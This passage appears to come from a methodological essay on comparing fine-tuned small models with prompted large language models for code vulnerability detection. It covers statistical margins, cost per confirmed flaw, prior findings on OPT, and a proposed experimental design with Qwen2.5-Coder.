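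Testing both models on the same samples narrows the margin of error on the gap between them, because both tend to fail on hard samples. But functions from the same project resemble each other, which widens the margin. A standard way to estimate it is the bootstrap, which recalculates the gap thousands of times on random resamples of the test data. Resampling whole projects instead of single functions accounts for the resemblance.

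A fair comparison should also account for cost, and the cost per confirmed flaw, including the reviewer's time, is more useful than the cost per function. Li and colleagues spent $2,400 on three GPT models, or about 3 cents per function for each model if the sum covers all three. Reviewing the warnings costs far more. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per warning, finding one real flaw takes about two hours with PDBERT and about four with GPT-4o mini.

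### A protocol that separates size from adaptation

Most comparisons set a small fine-tuned model against a large prompted one. Mosbach and colleagues showed how misleading this can be by fine-tuning and prompting OPT, a family of language models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Both methods used 16 examples. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The unfamiliar test contained pairs that share many words, but in which one sentence doesn't necessarily follow from the other.

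In one of these experiments, the prompted 30-billion-parameter model beat the fine-tuned 125-million-parameter model by 11 points on the unfamiliar test. When both models had 6.7 billion parameters, the fine-tuned one won by 12 points, and at 30 billion the two were about level. Extra training examples raised the smallest models' scores only on familiar data, while larger models improved on unfamiliar data as well.

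These results come from English sentences and small training sets, so they may not carry over to code. Other experiments with matched models do not all agree either. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) gave large models new information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and found that prompting generalised better in some cases.

A similar experiment on vulnerability detection could use Qwen2.5-Coder, which comes in sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters:

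1. Choose the main score before testing. Balanced accuracy suits unrelated functions, and correct pairs minus reversed pairs suits patches.
2. Collect training functions from one group of projects up to a fixed date. Label them twice, once with the usual rule that every function changed by a security fix was vulnerable, and once by expert review.
3. Build four test sets: familiar projects before the date, new projects before it, and each group again after every model's training cutoff. Experts label all four by the same rule. Remove exact and near duplicates of the training data.
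4. Include about 600 vulnerable functions with their patches in each test set, plus 2,000 unrelated safe functions. By the formula above, balanced accuracy on the patch pairs then has a margin of at most about 3 points. Correct pairs minus reversed pairs has one of at most about 6, because its scale is twice as wide. The precision formula then converts the results to a realistic base rate.
5. Test each size of Qwen zero-shot, few-shot with examples from the training set, and fine-tuned on each set of labels. Add fine-tuned CodeBERT and UniXcoder to link the results to earlier work, and a current frontier model with a prompt.
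6. Choose prompts, training settings and cut-offs on validation functions from the training projects, then leave them unchanged.
7. Run every condition five times, with different random seeds and examples. Repeat the main conditions with inputs cut to 512 tokens.

For clone detection, functionalities would take the place of projects. Each explanation of the gap predicts a different pattern of results:

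| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning makes models fragile | At every size, the fine-tuned version loses more on new code than the prompted version of the same model |
| Small models generalise poorly | Scores on new code rise with size, and the two methods differ little at any given size |
| Fine-tuning is fragile only in small models | The fine-tuned versions' extra loss shrinks as size increases |
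| Wrong labels cause the loss | Training on the expert labels removes most of the drop, with the same functions and models |
| The new code is harder | All models lose similar amounts, including prompted ones that score well above chance |
| Prompted models memorised the older code | Their scores fall after the cutoff even on familiar projects, and fall more than the fine-tuned models' scores |
| Large models benefit from reading more code | Their advantage disappears when every model receives the same 512 tokens |

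Several of these patterns could appear together, and the design can estimate how much each contributes.

The full design is expensive, mainly because of the expert labelling. A smaller team could keep two sizes of Qwen, one set of labels, and two test sets: familiar projects before the date and new projects after every cutoff. It could not separate the effect of new projects from the effect of later dates, but it could still tell whether size or fine-tuning accounts for more of the gap.
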